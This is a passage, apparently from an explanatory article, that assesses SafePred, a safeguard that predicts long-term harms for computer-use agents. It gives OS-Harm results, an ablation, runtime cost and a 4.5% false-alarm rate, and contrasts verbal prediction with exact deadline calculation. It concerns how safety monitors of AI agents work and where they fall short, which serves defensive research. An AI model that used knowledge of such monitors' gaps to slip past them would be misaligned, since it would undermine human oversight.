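| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current state | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

The paper reports that SafePred completed 35% of the long-term tasks, but 35% is its completion rate for all of OS-Harm. Subtracting its results on the short-term tasks leaves 11 completed long-term tasks, or 25%. SafePred therefore prevented three violations and completed one more task than the unprotected agent. General safety instructions prevented the same number of violations, but the agent completed very few tasks with them.

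When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell to about 93%, the same as with no safeguard. This suggests that the prediction matters, though the difference is only about three tasks. The results are also limited because a language model judged compliance and the tests did not run long enough for most delayed harms to occur. For example, the tests show that the agent avoided storing a password in plain text, but not whether anyone would have stolen it.

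SafePred took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If those errors were independent, a task with 30 safe actions would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Because the agent can revise its action and continue, most false alarms would delay the task rather than make it fail.

Descriptions in words are better suited to dangers that follow a familiar pattern, such as changing software that other programs rely on, than to deadlines that depend on exact quantities. A language model might predict that vacuuming will drain the battery, but the care robot needs the latest time it can stop, which is about 17:42. It can calculate this from its battery level and charging rate, without simulating anything.
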